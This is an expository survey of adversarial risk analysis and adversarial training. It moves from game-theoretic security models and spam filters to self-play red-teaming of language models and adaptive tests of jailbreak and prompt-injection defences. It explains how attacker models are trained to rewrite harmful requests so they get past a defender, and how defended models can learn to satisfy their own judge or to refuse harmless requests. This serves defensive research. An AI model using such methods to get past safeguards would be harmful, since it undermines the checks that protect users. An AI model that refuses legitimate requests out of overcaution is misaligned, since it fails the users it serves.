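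Harsanyi's objection is stronger when the attacker can see the defence. If the defender always covers A, an attack on B earns 2 and an attack on A earns nothing. A defender who still assigns A an 80 percent probability of attack, because of last year's log, is maximising expected utility given that belief. Kadane and Larkey's rule does not rule out the belief, even though the belief ignores the attacker's known payoffs. A defender can use expected utility to choose a defence once the attack probabilities are set, but still needs a way to find them. Adversarial risk analysis derives them by provisionally assuming that the attacker also maximises expected utility.

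Jorn Rothe raises a different objection, that expected utility requires a player to hold a specific belief about a non-rational opponent even with no basis for one. He proposes beliefs that need not add up to 1. A defender might give attacks on A a weight of 0.5 and attacks on B a weight of 0.3. A cautious defender would assign the missing 0.2 to whichever attack does more harm, so covering A would have a value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 3.5. This is close to planning for a range of attack frequencies and has the same difficulty, because someone has to choose how much weight to leave out.

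### What the players have to know about each other

Standard game theory usually assumes common knowledge, where each player knows the other's payoffs and beliefs, knows that the other knows them, and so on. *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2019) calls this assumption unrealistic in security. Attackers have good reason to hide what they want and what they can do.

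When neither side sees the other's choice, each needs to know the other's payoffs. This assumption is weaker when the attacker moves second and sees the defence, because then only the defender needs to know the attacker's payoffs.

Harsanyi himself had developed a way to relax the assumption. In his model, each player has a "type" that determines the player's payoffs and beliefs, and the opponent cannot see it. Both players know the probabilities of the types. Rios and Rios Insua (2012), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, think this still assumes too much, because the players would have to reveal their beliefs about each other to calculate the equilibrium. For a spam filter, the spammer would have to know what probabilities the operator assigns to the spammer's costs.

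Banks, Gallego and colleagues list further criticisms of game theory in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020). People often don't behave as it predicts, a game may have several equilibria, and solutions can be expensive because they prepare for the most damaging attack. The last criticism applies to the minimax rule but not to the commitment rule, which already allows the attacker to have aims other than doing the most damage. Banks and colleagues accept that none of their criticisms is decisive.

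They also show that adversarial risk analysis and Harsanyi's method, given the same probabilities, recommend the same defence when the attacker sees the defence before choosing. The attacker's unknown costs are its type in Harsanyi's sense. The recommendations can differ when the two sides choose simultaneously, because the defender's beliefs about the attacker need not match what the attacker believes.

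### From uncertain payoffs to attack probabilities

Suppose the attacker will see defence d and choose attack a, which leads to outcome s. The attacker's expected utility is

ψ_A(d, a) = Σ u_A(a, s) p_A(s | d, a), summed over the outcomes s,

where u_A is the attacker's utility and p_A is the attacker's probability for each outcome. The defender doesn't know either of these and proceeds as follows.

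1. Put a probability distribution on the unknown parts of u_A and p_A, based on whatever evidence there is about attackers.
2. Draw one set of values from that distribution and find the attack with the highest ψ_A(d, a) for each defence d.
3. Repeat this K times. The estimated probability p(a | d) is the share of draws in which a was the best attack against d.
4. Choose the defence with the smallest expected loss, Σ p(a | d) L(d, a), where L(d, a) is the defender's own expected loss when d meets a.

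Each simulated attacker always chooses its best attack, so the probabilities come from the defender's uncertainty about which attacker they face. Rios and Rios Insua contrast this with an earlier method that estimates the attacker's utilities as single numbers and makes the probability of each attack proportional to its expected utility. In the two-route example with a switching cost of 2 and q = 0.7, an attack on A earns 1.5 and an attack on B earns 1.1. The earlier method would give B a probability of about 42 percent, although an attacker with these payoffs who maximises expected utility would never choose B.

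### An uncertain switching cost

Suppose the defender thinks the cost of switching to B is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 3. The other payoffs stay the same, and the attacker can see q, the probability that the defender covers A. An attack on A earns 5 − 5q, and an attack on B earns 1 + 3q minus the switching cost. The attacker therefore chooses B if the cost is below 8q − 4.

When q is between 0.625 and 0.875, the probability of this is (8q − 4 − 1)/2 = 4q − 2.5. Below that range the attacker never chooses B, and above it the attacker always does. Within the range, the defender's expected loss is

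(3.5 − 4q)(10 − 9q) + (4q − 2.5)(1 + 5q) = 56q² − 80q + 32.5.

The expected loss is smallest at q = 5/7 (about 71 percent), where it is about 3.93, compared with 4.21 for the minimax defence. A defender who treated the average cost of 2 as certain would choose q = 0.75 and expect to lose 3.25. But half of the possible attackers would choose B at that coverage, so the expected loss would be 4.00.

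With an uncertain cost, raising q slightly makes a switch only slightly more likely, so the expected loss changes smoothly instead of jumping as it did under the commitment rule. The best defence then carries some risk of a switch. At q = 5/7, the attacker chooses B with probability 5/14, or about 36 percent. Lowering q to 0.625 would remove the risk, since every attacker would choose A, but the loss would be 4.375.

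This example can be solved by hand, but a simulation would give nearly the same answer. At q = 5/7, the attacker switches if the cost is below about 1.71. In 1,000 random draws between 1 and 3, about 357 would fall below that figure, with a typical error of about 15. The defender would repeat the count at other values of q and compare the losses.

The defender can also calculate the value of better information. A defender who learned the exact cost before choosing q would lose about 3.24 on average, so research that revealed it would reduce the average loss by about 0.69 per attack.

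### Attack probabilities that depend on the defence

A defender who counts past attacks and one who uses adversarial risk analysis both minimise expected loss. The first uses one probability for each attack, while the second uses a separate probability for each combination of attack and defence.

After a year at q = 5/7, the first defender would find that 64 percent of attacks had targeted A and would switch to always covering A, expecting a loss of 2.79. The second defender would predict that every attacker would then move to B, causing a loss of 6.

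A defence can also change attack probabilities by revealing information. In an example from Rios and Rios Insua, a defender has divided a fixed amount of protection equally between two sites. The attacker doesn't know the split but will see any transfer between them. An attack succeeds with probability 1 minus the attacked site's share of the protection. The defender believes the attacker probably overestimates the protection at Site 1.

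The best choice is to move 15 percent of the total from Site 1 to Site 2, leaving 35 percent at Site 1 and 65 percent at Site 2. In simulation, the attacker then has a 94 percent probability of choosing Site 2, where the protection is stronger. The attack fails with probability 0.06 × 0.35 + 0.94 × 0.65, or about 63 percent, compared with 50 percent without a transfer. Moving much more would lead the attacker to conclude that Site 1 was now weaker. If the division were public, it would be best to keep it equal.

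### A spam filter with an uncertain spammer

Naveiro and colleagues applied the method to the problem that Dalvi and colleagues had studied with full information. The earlier filter assumed that a known spammer would turn each message x into one particular disguise. The new filter assigns a probability to each possible disguise, so the probability of receiving the message x′ if it is spam becomes

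P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x → x′) P(x | spam), summed over every message x that could become x′.

P(x → x′) is the probability that the spammer would turn x into x′, which the defender estimates by simulation. The earlier filter is the special case in which all these probabilities are 0 or 1.

Suppose a message makes up 0.1 percent of unaltered spam and 0.5 percent of honest mail, so it looks honest. Two other messages, which make up 2 percent and 1 percent of unaltered spam, could become this one if the spammer added a word. If the simulation gives probabilities of 60 and 30 percent for those changes, and 10 percent for leaving the original message as it is, then the message's share of spam after the attack is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.51 percent, about three times its share of honest mail.

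In the experiments, the simulated spammer gained 5 if a message got through, lost 5 if the filter blocked it, and lost 0.5 for adding a word. The utility of an outcome was exp(ρ(Y − B)), where Y is the gain or loss from the filter's decision, B is the loss from changing the message, and ρ measures the spammer's appetite for risk. With ρ = 0.5, a message that has a 90 percent chance of being blocked is worth altering if one extra word reduces that chance below about 87 percent, so the spammer will alter most messages.

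The defender didn't know these values exactly. Its distributions for the gain and the loss each had a mean of 5 and a small variance, and the cost of a word and the appetite for risk could each be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The defender was also unsure how likely the spammer thought each message was to be blocked. Naveiro and colleagues varied this last uncertainty to see how much it mattered.

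They used Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 messages, of which 1,813 are spam. The features are the presence or absence of 54 words. They trained on three quarters of the messages, tested on the rest, and averaged over 100 random splits. Under the one-word attack described earlier, which reduces the accuracy of naive Bayes to 76.1 percent and gets half the spam through, the new filter classified 91.9 percent of messages correctly and let through 17.7 percent of the spam. It also blocked only 1.9 percent of honest mail, compared with about 7 percent for naive Bayes. (The published table gives 68 percent for naive Bayes, but that is impossible with an accuracy of 76.1 percent.)

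In a harder test, the spammer could add up to two words. To save time, the new filter used only a sample half as large as the set of possible original messages.

| Collection | Filter | Accuracy | Honest mail blocked | Spam let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | Naive Bayes | 72.4% | 6.6% | 60.1% |
| Spambase | New filter | 90.4% | 3.7% | 18.7% |
| Enron-Spam | Naive Bayes | 53.4% | 28.3% | 100% |
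| Enron-Spam | New filter | 82.4% | 13.2% | 30.5% |
| Ling-Spam | Naive Bayes | 80.0% | 4.0% | 100% |
| Ling-Spam | New filter | 95.8% | 3.9% | 5.7% |

On two of the three collections, two extra words were enough to get all the spam past naive Bayes. These comparisons show what a defender loses by ignoring the attacker, but not whether it helps to account for uncertainty about the attacker.

In a separate experiment, Naveiro and colleagues compared the new filter with a game-theoretic one that treated the spammer's beliefs about being blocked as known. When the spammer behaved almost as expected, the two filters performed similarly, though the new one did worse if it allowed for too much uncertainty. As the spammer's beliefs moved further from the assumed values, the game-theoretic filter lost accuracy while the new one stayed above 89 percent. In that test, the spammer's beliefs came from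 the same family of distributions that the new filter used. When the beliefs varied in a different way, the new filter's accuracy was still above 87 percent in every case.

The new filter even did better on attacked mail than naive Bayes did on unaltered mail. Naveiro and colleagues explain that the simulated spammer very rarely leaves spam unaltered, so the filter can let through honest messages that resemble unaltered spam. It could also let through unaltered spam itself, as could the filter of Dalvi and colleagues, but the experiments varied the spammer's beliefs only around the values the defender had assumed.

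### Beliefs about beliefs

The two-route calculation assumed that the attacker could see q. An attacker who cannot see q relies instead on p, their own probability that A is covered, and chooses B if the switching cost is below 8p − 4. The defender then needs a distribution for p as well. The defender might get one by modelling how the attacker predicts the defence, but that requires estimating what the attacker thinks the defender believes about attacks, and so on without end.

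The defender's best choice can reverse depending on how many steps ahead the defender reasons. If attackers repeat last year's pattern and mostly attack A, the defender should cover A. An attacker who expects this will attack B, so a defender who anticipates that attack should cover B. But an attacker who anticipates that defence will attack A, and the loss will be 10.

Banks and colleagues cite experiments in which people rarely reasoned beyond the second level, except in highly structured games such as chess. This gives a defender some reason to stop early, but it is weaker evidence about criminals who can test a system over several weeks. Rios and Rios Insua suggest going only as deep as the available information allows. At the deepest level, the defender uses a distribution that expresses ignorance, such as one that treats all probabilities as equally likely, and checks whether the recommendation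 depends on it. If it does, the defender should gather more information before relying on the recommendation.

Their example is a decision about whether to put undercover marshals on all flights. The defender thinks 80 percent of possible attackers would analyse the defender's decision and the other 20 percent would simply assume that marshals are likely. For the first group, the defender follows the reasoning back one step and then treats every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. In simulation, the probability that an attacker will attempt a hijacking is 84 percent for the first group, 39 percent for the second, and 75 percent overall. On the defender's utility scale, using marshals is worth 74.0 and not using them 45.9.

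With the utilities in the example, marshals are the better choice whenever the probability of an attempt is above about 31 percent. The defender would use them even if every attacker belonged to the second group, so in this case it hardly matters exactly where the reasoning stops.

Banks and colleagues suggest assigning probabilities to different kinds of reasoning, for instance one third each to attackers who look for an equilibrium, attackers who don't think strategically, and attackers who plan against a non-strategic defender. Suppose a mixture of this kind gives attacks on B a probability of 50 percent in the two-route example. If the attacker can't see q, this probability is the same for every q, so the defender has no reason to randomise and always covers A, with an expected loss of 3.5. But an attacker who can reproduce the calculation will attack B, and the loss will be 6. A defender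 who has little evidence about how attackers reason may prefer the minimax defence, whose expected loss is 4.21 however they reason.

In *Adversarial risk analysis*, Banks, Petralia and Wang (2011) compared the method with minimax in simple gambling games. They found it easier to compute, better at accounting for unequal information and closer to how people play. This last property helps a defender predict ordinary attackers, but it gives no guarantee against an unusually careful one.

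### Errors in the probabilities

The defender should also check distributions that come from evidence. The next table shows what happens in the two-route example if the defender assumes costs between 1 and 3, and so chooses q = 5/7, but the correct range is different. In every row, all costs within the range are equally likely.

| Correct range of switching costs | Best q | Expected loss at best q | Expected loss at q = 5/7 |
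|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0.71 | 3.93 | 3.93 |
| 0 to 4 | 0.73 | 3.99 | 4.00 |
| 2 to 4 | 0.78 | 3.21 | 3.57 |
| 0 to 2 | 0.65 | 4.21 | 4.43 |

Doubling the width of the range makes almost no difference to the best defence. An error in its centre matters more, and overestimating switching costs is the only mistake in the table that leaves the defender worse off than under the minimax rule. But at q = 5/7 the loss is about 3.57 from an attack on A and 4.57 from an attack on B, so even if every attacker chose B, the defender would lose only 0.36 more than under minimax. A defender who is unsure about this choice of q should therefore check whether typical switching costs are lower than expected before narrowing the range.

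Attacks missing from the model are harder to deal with. In the spam experiments the spammer could only add words, so the filter assigned zero probability to disguises that replace words with synonyms. More draws will not reveal an attack that isn't in the model. Suppose the two-route example has a third route that causes a loss of 9 whichever route the defender covers, and 10 percent of attackers use it regardless of q. The best q is still 5/7, but the expected loss rises from 3.93 to 4.44. If attackers move to the third route because the first two have become less profitable, the defender's choice of q may also be wrong.

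A simpler problem is that a listed attack may never come up in the simulation and so get a probability of zero. Naveiro and colleagues suggest adding 1 to the count for every possible attack before calculating the shares. With 100 draws and three possible attacks, an attack that never came up would then get a probability of 1/103. According to Banks and colleagues, avoiding zeros ensures that the method never recommends a defence when another does at least as well against every listed attack and better against at least one.

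### Computing cost and wider use

To classify one message, the filter has to check every original message that could have become it and run a simulation for each. With 54 words there are 2^54 possible alterations, or about 18 quadrillion. Limiting the spammer to a few added words makes the problem manageable but increases the risk of leaving out a real attack.

Naveiro and colleagues reduced the work further by sampling from the possible originals. In the one-word test, a sample half the size of the full set gave 90.5 percent accuracy, compared with 91.9 percent for the complete calculation, and typically took half the time. A sample a tenth the size gave 84.1 percent accuracy and let through 37 percent of the spam. Running the calculations in parallel on 16 processor cores made them almost five times faster.

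The method is easier to apply when the defender has few options and enough time to compare them. Banks and colleagues describe studies of railway security, cyber insurance and ships at risk from piracy. In each, an analyst can spend days on a single decision, while a spam filter has to classify each message as it arrives.

Extending this method to current classifiers would take further work, because the filter requires the probability of each message within spam and within honest mail, which naive Bayes provides but many neural networks don't. Naveiro and colleagues leave classifiers that don't provide these probabilities to later research, along with repeated play, in which the defender would use each observed attack to update the distributions for the attacker's utilities and beliefs. Rios Insua and colleagues describe a version for attackers who may have altered the training data as well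 as the inputs. The defender averages over the possible original training sets and inputs, weighting each by the probability that an attack turned it into what the defender observed.

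## Training a model against attacks computed during training

Adversarial training is easier to apply to neural networks than the method of Naveiro and colleagues. The defender needs only a loss function and a way to search for harmful changes to an input. The defender then trains the model on the changed inputs that the search finds.

### The minimax objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of adversarial training as one formula. Let θ be the model's parameters, L(θ, x, y) the loss on an input x whose correct label is y, and S the set of changes the attacker may make. The defender looks for the θ that minimises

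ρ(θ) = E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with (x, y) drawn from the data.

In their experiments on images, S contains every change that alters each pixel by at most a fixed amount ε. The attacker in the formula sees the finished model and the input, then chooses the change δ from S that makes the loss as large as possible. The formula is the commitment rule for an attacker whose gain is the defender's loss, except that the defender does not randomise.

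The formula takes the worst case over changes to each input but averages over the inputs. Suppose 5 percent of the images that a car's classifier receives are stop signs. One model fails under attack on every stop sign and on nothing else, while another fails on a random 5 percent of all images. If every failure causes the same loss, ρ is the same for both models. But an attacker who can choose which sign to tamper with will choose a stop sign and will always succeed against the first model.

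Adversarial training does not assume a fixed distribution over how attackers alter inputs, but it still assumes one over which inputs they alter. A defender who expects attackers to target certain inputs more often can give those inputs more weight in the average training loss.

### One training step in numbers

Each training step has an inner part, which searches for the change to the input that raises the loss most, and an outer part, which adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the changed input. For a linear classifier, both are short calculations.

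Suppose a classifier computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and predicts class +1 if the score is positive and −1 otherwise. For an input whose true class is y, the loss is max(0, 1 − y × score), which is zero when the score has the correct sign and is at least 1 away from zero. The weights are currently w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 4. An input of class +1 has features x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.2, so its score is 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 and its loss is 0.

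In the inner part, the attacker may change each feature by up to 0.3. Both weights are positive, so the worst change lowers both features by the full 0.3, to 0.7 and −0.1. The score becomes 0.35 − 0.4 = −0.05, which is on the wrong side of zero, and the loss rises to 1.05.

In the outer part, training moves the weights in the direction that reduces this loss, which for class +1 is the direction of the changed input. With a step size of 1, the new weights are 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2 and 4 − 0.1 = 3.9. Both are still positive, so the worst change is the same. The score under attack is now 0.84 − 0.39 = 0.45, and the loss has fallen to 0.55. Ordinary training would not have changed the weights, because the loss on the unaltered input was 0.

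A neural network has no such formula for the worst change, so Mądry and colleagues use a search called projected gradient descent. It starts from a random change within S and makes the small adjustment that would raise the loss fastest. If the result lies outside S, it moves to the nearest allowed change. It repeats these steps several times. With seven rounds, each update of the network takes about eight gradient calculations instead of one.

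Danskin's theorem justifies the outer part. For smooth functions, a step that reduces the loss at the exact worst change also reduces the worst-case loss. Neural networks are not perfectly smooth, and the search finds the worst change only approximately, but the loss on attacked training images still fell steadily in the experiments.

### What the training covers

If ρ is close to zero, hardly any change in S can fool the model on typical data, but this guarantee does not cover changes outside S. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits despite changes of up to ε = 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its accuracy dropped sharply soon after attacks exceeded that size. A sticker on a road sign is also outside S, because it changes a few pixels by much more than a small ε. Making S very large does not solve the problem, because an attacker who can change every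 pixel by 0.5 can turn any image into uniform grey.

The guarantee also depends on finding the worst change. Mądry and colleagues tried training with a quicker, single-step search. When ε was large, the network learned to resist the narrow range of changes this search produced, but it did not resist the repeated search and performed poorly on ordinary images.

To check the repeated search, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients would not find changes that raise the loss much further, though they could not rule out isolated ones that the search had missed.

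The network also has to be large enough. Small networks trained against the repeated search gave every image the same label, even though networks of the same size were accurate after ordinary training.

The next table gives results for a larger network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. Attacks could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Test images | Correctly classified |
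|---|---|
| Unaltered | 87.3% |
| Single-step attack | 56.1% |
| 7-step attack | 50.0% |
| 20-step attack | 45.8% |
| 7-step attack prepared on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |

With ordinary training, the same type of network classified 95.2 percent of unaltered images correctly, so adversarial training lowered accuracy on these images by about 8 percentage points. For handwritten digits, it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by only 0.4 points, from 99.2 to 98.8 percent. The adversarially trained digit network scored 89.3 percent under the strongest attack tried, while the ordinary network scored 6.4 percent under a single-step attack.

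Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell each time the attacker searched for longer, so 45.8 percent is an upper limit on how well that network resists attacks in S. The figure dates from 2017, and a defender choosing a model today should not take it as the best available. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) lists later work that aimed to improve robustness with extra unlabelled images or computer-generated ones.

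### When alternating best replies fail

In the worked example, the defender adjusted the weights a little after each attack. Balcan and colleagues studied a defender that instead fits the attacked data completely before the next attack.

Suppose the second feature averages 0.2 in class +1 and −0.2 in class −1, and the attacker can move it by 0.3. If its weight is positive, the attacker lowers its average in class +1 to −0.1. A defender who fits the shifted data gives the feature a negative weight. The attacker then raises the average to 0.5, and the defender makes the weight positive again. The defender who moved protection between routes A and B after every recount was caught in the same cycle.

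Balcan and colleagues prove that the weight on such a feature never has the same sign, positive or negative, two rounds in a row. If there are enough of these features, training does not converge. The game still has an equilibrium, and every equilibrium gives the same classifier. In equilibrium, the attacker moves the feature's average to zero and the defender gives the feature no weight. Moving the average to zero takes a change of only 0.2, which is less than the largest change available to the attacker.

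For a linear classifier, the defender can reach this solution directly. The worst change lowers the score on the correct side by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so the defender can minimise the average of

max(0, 1 − y × score + ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)),

plus the usual penalty on large weights. The formula now includes the attacker's reply, as the commitment rule requires.

Balcan and colleagues compared the two methods on artificial data with one strong feature, which matched the class 70 percent of the time, and about 2,000 weak ones that the attacker could reverse. Alternating best replies produced a classifier with 100 percent accuracy on ordinary data and 0 percent under attack. Minimising the formula directly produced a classifier with 70 percent accuracy on both, because it could rely only on the strong feature.

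The result is weaker evidence against the method of Mądry and colleagues, which makes one small update per attack, because the problem came from letting the defender adapt fully to each attack. When Balcan and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the two methods were about equally robust if the defender took one gradient step per round. With two more steps per round, the alternating method's accuracy under attack fell by almost 20 percent.

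*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) points out that theoretical work on these equilibria covers only toy models. It attributes robust overfitting, a related problem in practical networks, to a similar cause. Late in training, the network memorises features that an attacker can reverse, and its accuracy on new images under attack falls.

### Language models trained against a learned attacker

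The inner search is harder for language models because words don't vary continuously as pixels do. An attacker can also rewrite a prompt completely, so there is no obvious equivalent of a small ε. One solution is to train a model to write the attacks.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, a version of this training in which a single language model plays both attacker and defender.

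1. The program draws a seed prompt from a set of 26,000, half of them harmful requests and half harmless requests that resemble them.
2. In the attacker's role, the model rewrites the seed while trying to keep its intent.
3. In the defender's role, the model answers the rewritten prompt without seeing the attacker's reasoning.
4. A separate judge model labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal.
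5. Training adjusts the model to make well-rewarded outputs more likely in both roles.

Half of the seeds skip the second step, so the defender also trains on plain requests. The defender receives a reward for a harmless answer and a penalty for a harmful one. It also receives a reward for refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones, and a penalty for the reverse. The attacker receives the opposite reward, so it can also win by getting the defender to refuse a harmless prompt. Without harmless prompts, the defender could win every round by refusing. Both roles receive further rewards for using the required format, and the attacker for keeping the seed's intent.

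In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) train separate attacker and defender models because they think opposing goals interfere with each other inside one set of parameters. The attacker first learns from examples of rewritten prompts, since a model without this preparation often refused to write attacks. Training then alternates between 15 updates to the defender and 15 to the attacker, with the other model held fixed. In each defender update, the defender writes four answers to the same prompt, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely.

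### What the experiments found

Liu and colleagues tested Self-RedTeam on five models. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters. The attack success rates are the shares of harmful prompts from two public collections of disguised requests that drew a harmful answer. The last column is the model's win rate against a reference model in a test of general instruction-following.

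| Training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, WildGuardTest | Harmless prompts answered | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.2% | 16.9% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks | 50.5% | 12.2% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play | 37.2% | 8.0% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

Training for both versions also included examples of ordinary conversation. Without those examples, self-play reduced the WildJailbreak rate further, to 27.2 percent, but the win rate fell to 21.0 percent.

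The trained model also did better against programs that adapt their prompts to its answers. One such program's success rate fell from 21.8 to 10.8 percent. The success rate of a program that spreads an attack over several turns of conversation fell less, from 76 to 66 percent.

Self-play also produced more varied attacks. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3 percent of its attacks used the same tactic. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30 percent.

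On the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, MAGIC reduced attack success on WildJailbreak from 70.1 to 19.8 percent, while Self-RedTeam reduced it to 44.2 percent. When Wen and colleagues kept the attacker fixed and trained only the defender, attack success fell further, to 12.7 percent, but that defender answered only 81.2 percent of the harmless prompts in another test, compared with 94.5 percent for the full method. In this comparison, an adapting attacker made the defender more useful but no harder to attack. Liu and colleagues' comparison with fixed attacks is better evidence that an adapting attacker improves safety.

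### The claim about equilibrium

Both teams prove that at equilibrium every prompt gets a safe response. Liu and colleagues consider a zero-sum game in which the defender gets a reward of −1 for an unsafe response and at least 0 for a safe one, and can always respond safely by refusing.

Suppose the game is at a Nash equilibrium, but some prompt gets an unsafe response. The attacker could send that prompt every time and limit the defender's reward to −1. The attacker is already making a best reply, so the defender's expected reward can be no higher than −1. But the defender could get at least 0 by refusing everything, so the defender is not making a best reply, which contradicts the assumption of an equilibrium.

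The argument assumes that a given prompt always gets the same response. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and Wen and colleagues object that the guarantee then holds only on average. Suppose a prompt gets an unsafe response worth −1 to the defender 10 percent of the time and a helpful one worth 0.5 the rest of the time. The defender's average reward is −0.1 + 0.45 = 0.35. If the attacker has another prompt whose best response is a refusal worth 0, the attacker will prefer that prompt because it gives the defender a lower reward, and the game can be at equilibrium while the first prompt still sometimes gets an unsafe response. A real attacker who sent the first prompt ten times would have about a 65 percent chance of getting at least one unsafe response.

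Wen and colleagues avoid this by using subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to make a best reply to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. If the defender had any chance of giving an unsafe response, it could do better by refusing in those cases, so every response it might give at equilibrium is safe. This guarantee is stronger, but it follows almost entirely from the definition of the equilibrium. The hard part is training a model to respond optimally to every prompt.

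### Whether the conditions hold

Both proofs assume that every prompt has a safe response. This is nearly always true for a chat assistant, which can refuse. It is less clear for an assistant that is halfway through moving files or making payments, because stopping may also do harm.

The judge must also be right, because the proofs count anything that earns a reward of at least 0 as "safe". Wen and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that it is. On 320 harmful prompts from the HarmBench benchmark, the judge used in MAGIC's training and a second judge, GPT-4o, gave the original 7-billion-parameter model similar attack success rates of 25.0 and 25.6 percent. After training with MAGIC, the rates were 1.9 percent according to the training judge and 13.4 percent according to GPT-4o.

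The defender may have learned to satisfy its own judge, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the Self-RedTeam model, which normally learns from a different judge, showed a similar gap (4.7 and 19.4 percent). Wen and colleagues think GPT-4o's finer scale makes it stricter. Liu and colleagues found that a model trained with one judge still improved when another judge scored it. The improvement in safety is probably real, but its size depends on the judge.

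The condition that most clearly fails is that the attacker can find every prompt that would work. Wen and colleagues had their trained attacker model and an untrained one each rewrite 600 harmful requests once. The trained attacker did better against all four models outside the game, succeeding on 58.0 percent of requests against the original Qwen model, compared with 37.3 percent for the untrained attacker. Against the defender it had trained with, it succeeded on only 9.0 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the untrained attacker. The defender had learned to resist the trained attacker's attacks, including some that still worked on other models.

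On HarmBench, programs that searched for new prompts still succeeded against the MAGIC defender on 11 to 55 percent of requests, depending on the program. The attacker used in training is also limited to rewriting seed requests from a fixed collection, and in Self-RedTeam it gets a lower reward if it changes their intent. Liu and colleagues treat the rules on format and intent as constraints, so their guarantee covers only attackers who obey them. The objective of Mądry and colleagues had a similar limit, since it took the worst case over changes to the inputs but not over the inputs themselves.

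Finally, training has to reach an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues say that their theorem does not guarantee this. Wen and colleagues say that computing an exact equilibrium is generally intractable for large language models, and approximate one with alternating updates. Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, reach the same conclusion about the full game and check for safety only among prompts close to the current conversation.

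A stable training run does not prove that a model has reached the equilibrium in the proofs. In Self-RedTeam, the share of harmless responses settled near 100 percent during training, but the five trained models gave harmful answers to between 21 and 54 percent of the harmful prompts in WildJailbreak.

### How over-refusal enters

A model that refuses every request would satisfy the conclusion of both theorems. Only the rewards for answering harmless prompts discourage this, so their size matters. In MAGIC, the defender earns 1 for a harmless answer and −1 for a harmful one, and gains or loses another 0.5 depending on whether it was right to refuse. The combined rewards below assume that answering a harmful request produces harmful content.

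| | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Refuse | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Answering a harmful request earns 3 less than refusing it, while refusing a harmless one earns 1 less than answering it. A defender therefore does best to refuse whenever the probability that the request is harmful is above 1/4. An operator who thought a harmful answer 99 times as bad as a needless refusal would set the threshold at 1/100. These rewards correspond to H and B in the payoff table, the harm from a successful attack and the loss to legitimate use, and the operator has to choose them.

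Attackers can increase over-refusal without getting a harmful answer. As they get better at making harmful requests look harmless, a larger share of the requests written in that style is harmful. Once that share passes the threshold, the defender should refuse them all, including those from honest users.

Labelling requests by their seed can add to the problem. MAGIC bases the reward for refusing on the seed, which the defender never receives. If the attacker turns a harmful seed into a harmless question, the defender earns 0.5 for a harmless answer and 1.5 for refusing, so training teaches it to refuse harmless questions. Self-RedTeam reduces this risk by judging the rewritten prompt and rewarding the attacker for keeping the seed's intent.

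Training against attacks can make a model answer fewer harmless requests, and the size of this effect varies greatly between methods. With Self-RedTeam, the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that Llama 3.1 8B answered fell from 98.4 to 93.6 percent. When Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning step before each response, that share fell to 52.8 percent. They also tested latent adversarial training on the same model. It eliminated almost all harmful answers, but the share of harmless requests the model answered in another test fell from 92.4 to 0.4 percent.

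## Testing a defence with attackers who know it

If the defender in the two-route example always covers A, a test that replays last year's attacks gives an average loss of 2.0. This is a static evaluation. In an adaptive evaluation, the testers know the defence and design their attacks around it. Here they attack B every time because it is uncovered, and the loss is 6.

In the example, the defender could have read the 6 from the table. Nobody has a complete table of attacks on a language model, so the defender has to get people and programs to search for the worst ones, and the result depends heavily on how well they search.

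### Published defences that later failed

Weak tests have often misled the designers of defences for image classifiers. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, got past ten published methods for detecting altered images. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye and colleagues (2018) studied nine defences from one conference. Seven of these disrupted the gradients that attack programs follow but left the underlying weakness in place. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The other two defences held, including adversarial training as described by Mądry and colleagues. Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke all thirteen defences they studied, although the designers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks.

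Together, the three papers report thirty broken defences. These failures show that a good result in the designers' own tests was weak evidence that a defence would work. The researchers chose which defences to attack, so the count doesn't show what share of all defences would fail.

For images, a short program that follows gradients usually finds better attacks than a person can. Nasr and colleagues point out that testers have no equally reliable program for text. Many designers of language-model defences therefore tested their work with fixed collections of old malicious prompts, or ran general-purpose attack programs with little computing power and without adapting them to the defence.

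### Twelve defences for language models

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported adaptive tests of twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Three change the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Three train the model on examples of attacks. Four are filters, separate classifiers that screen text for signs of an attack. The last two run a check whose details the attacker supposedly doesn't know.

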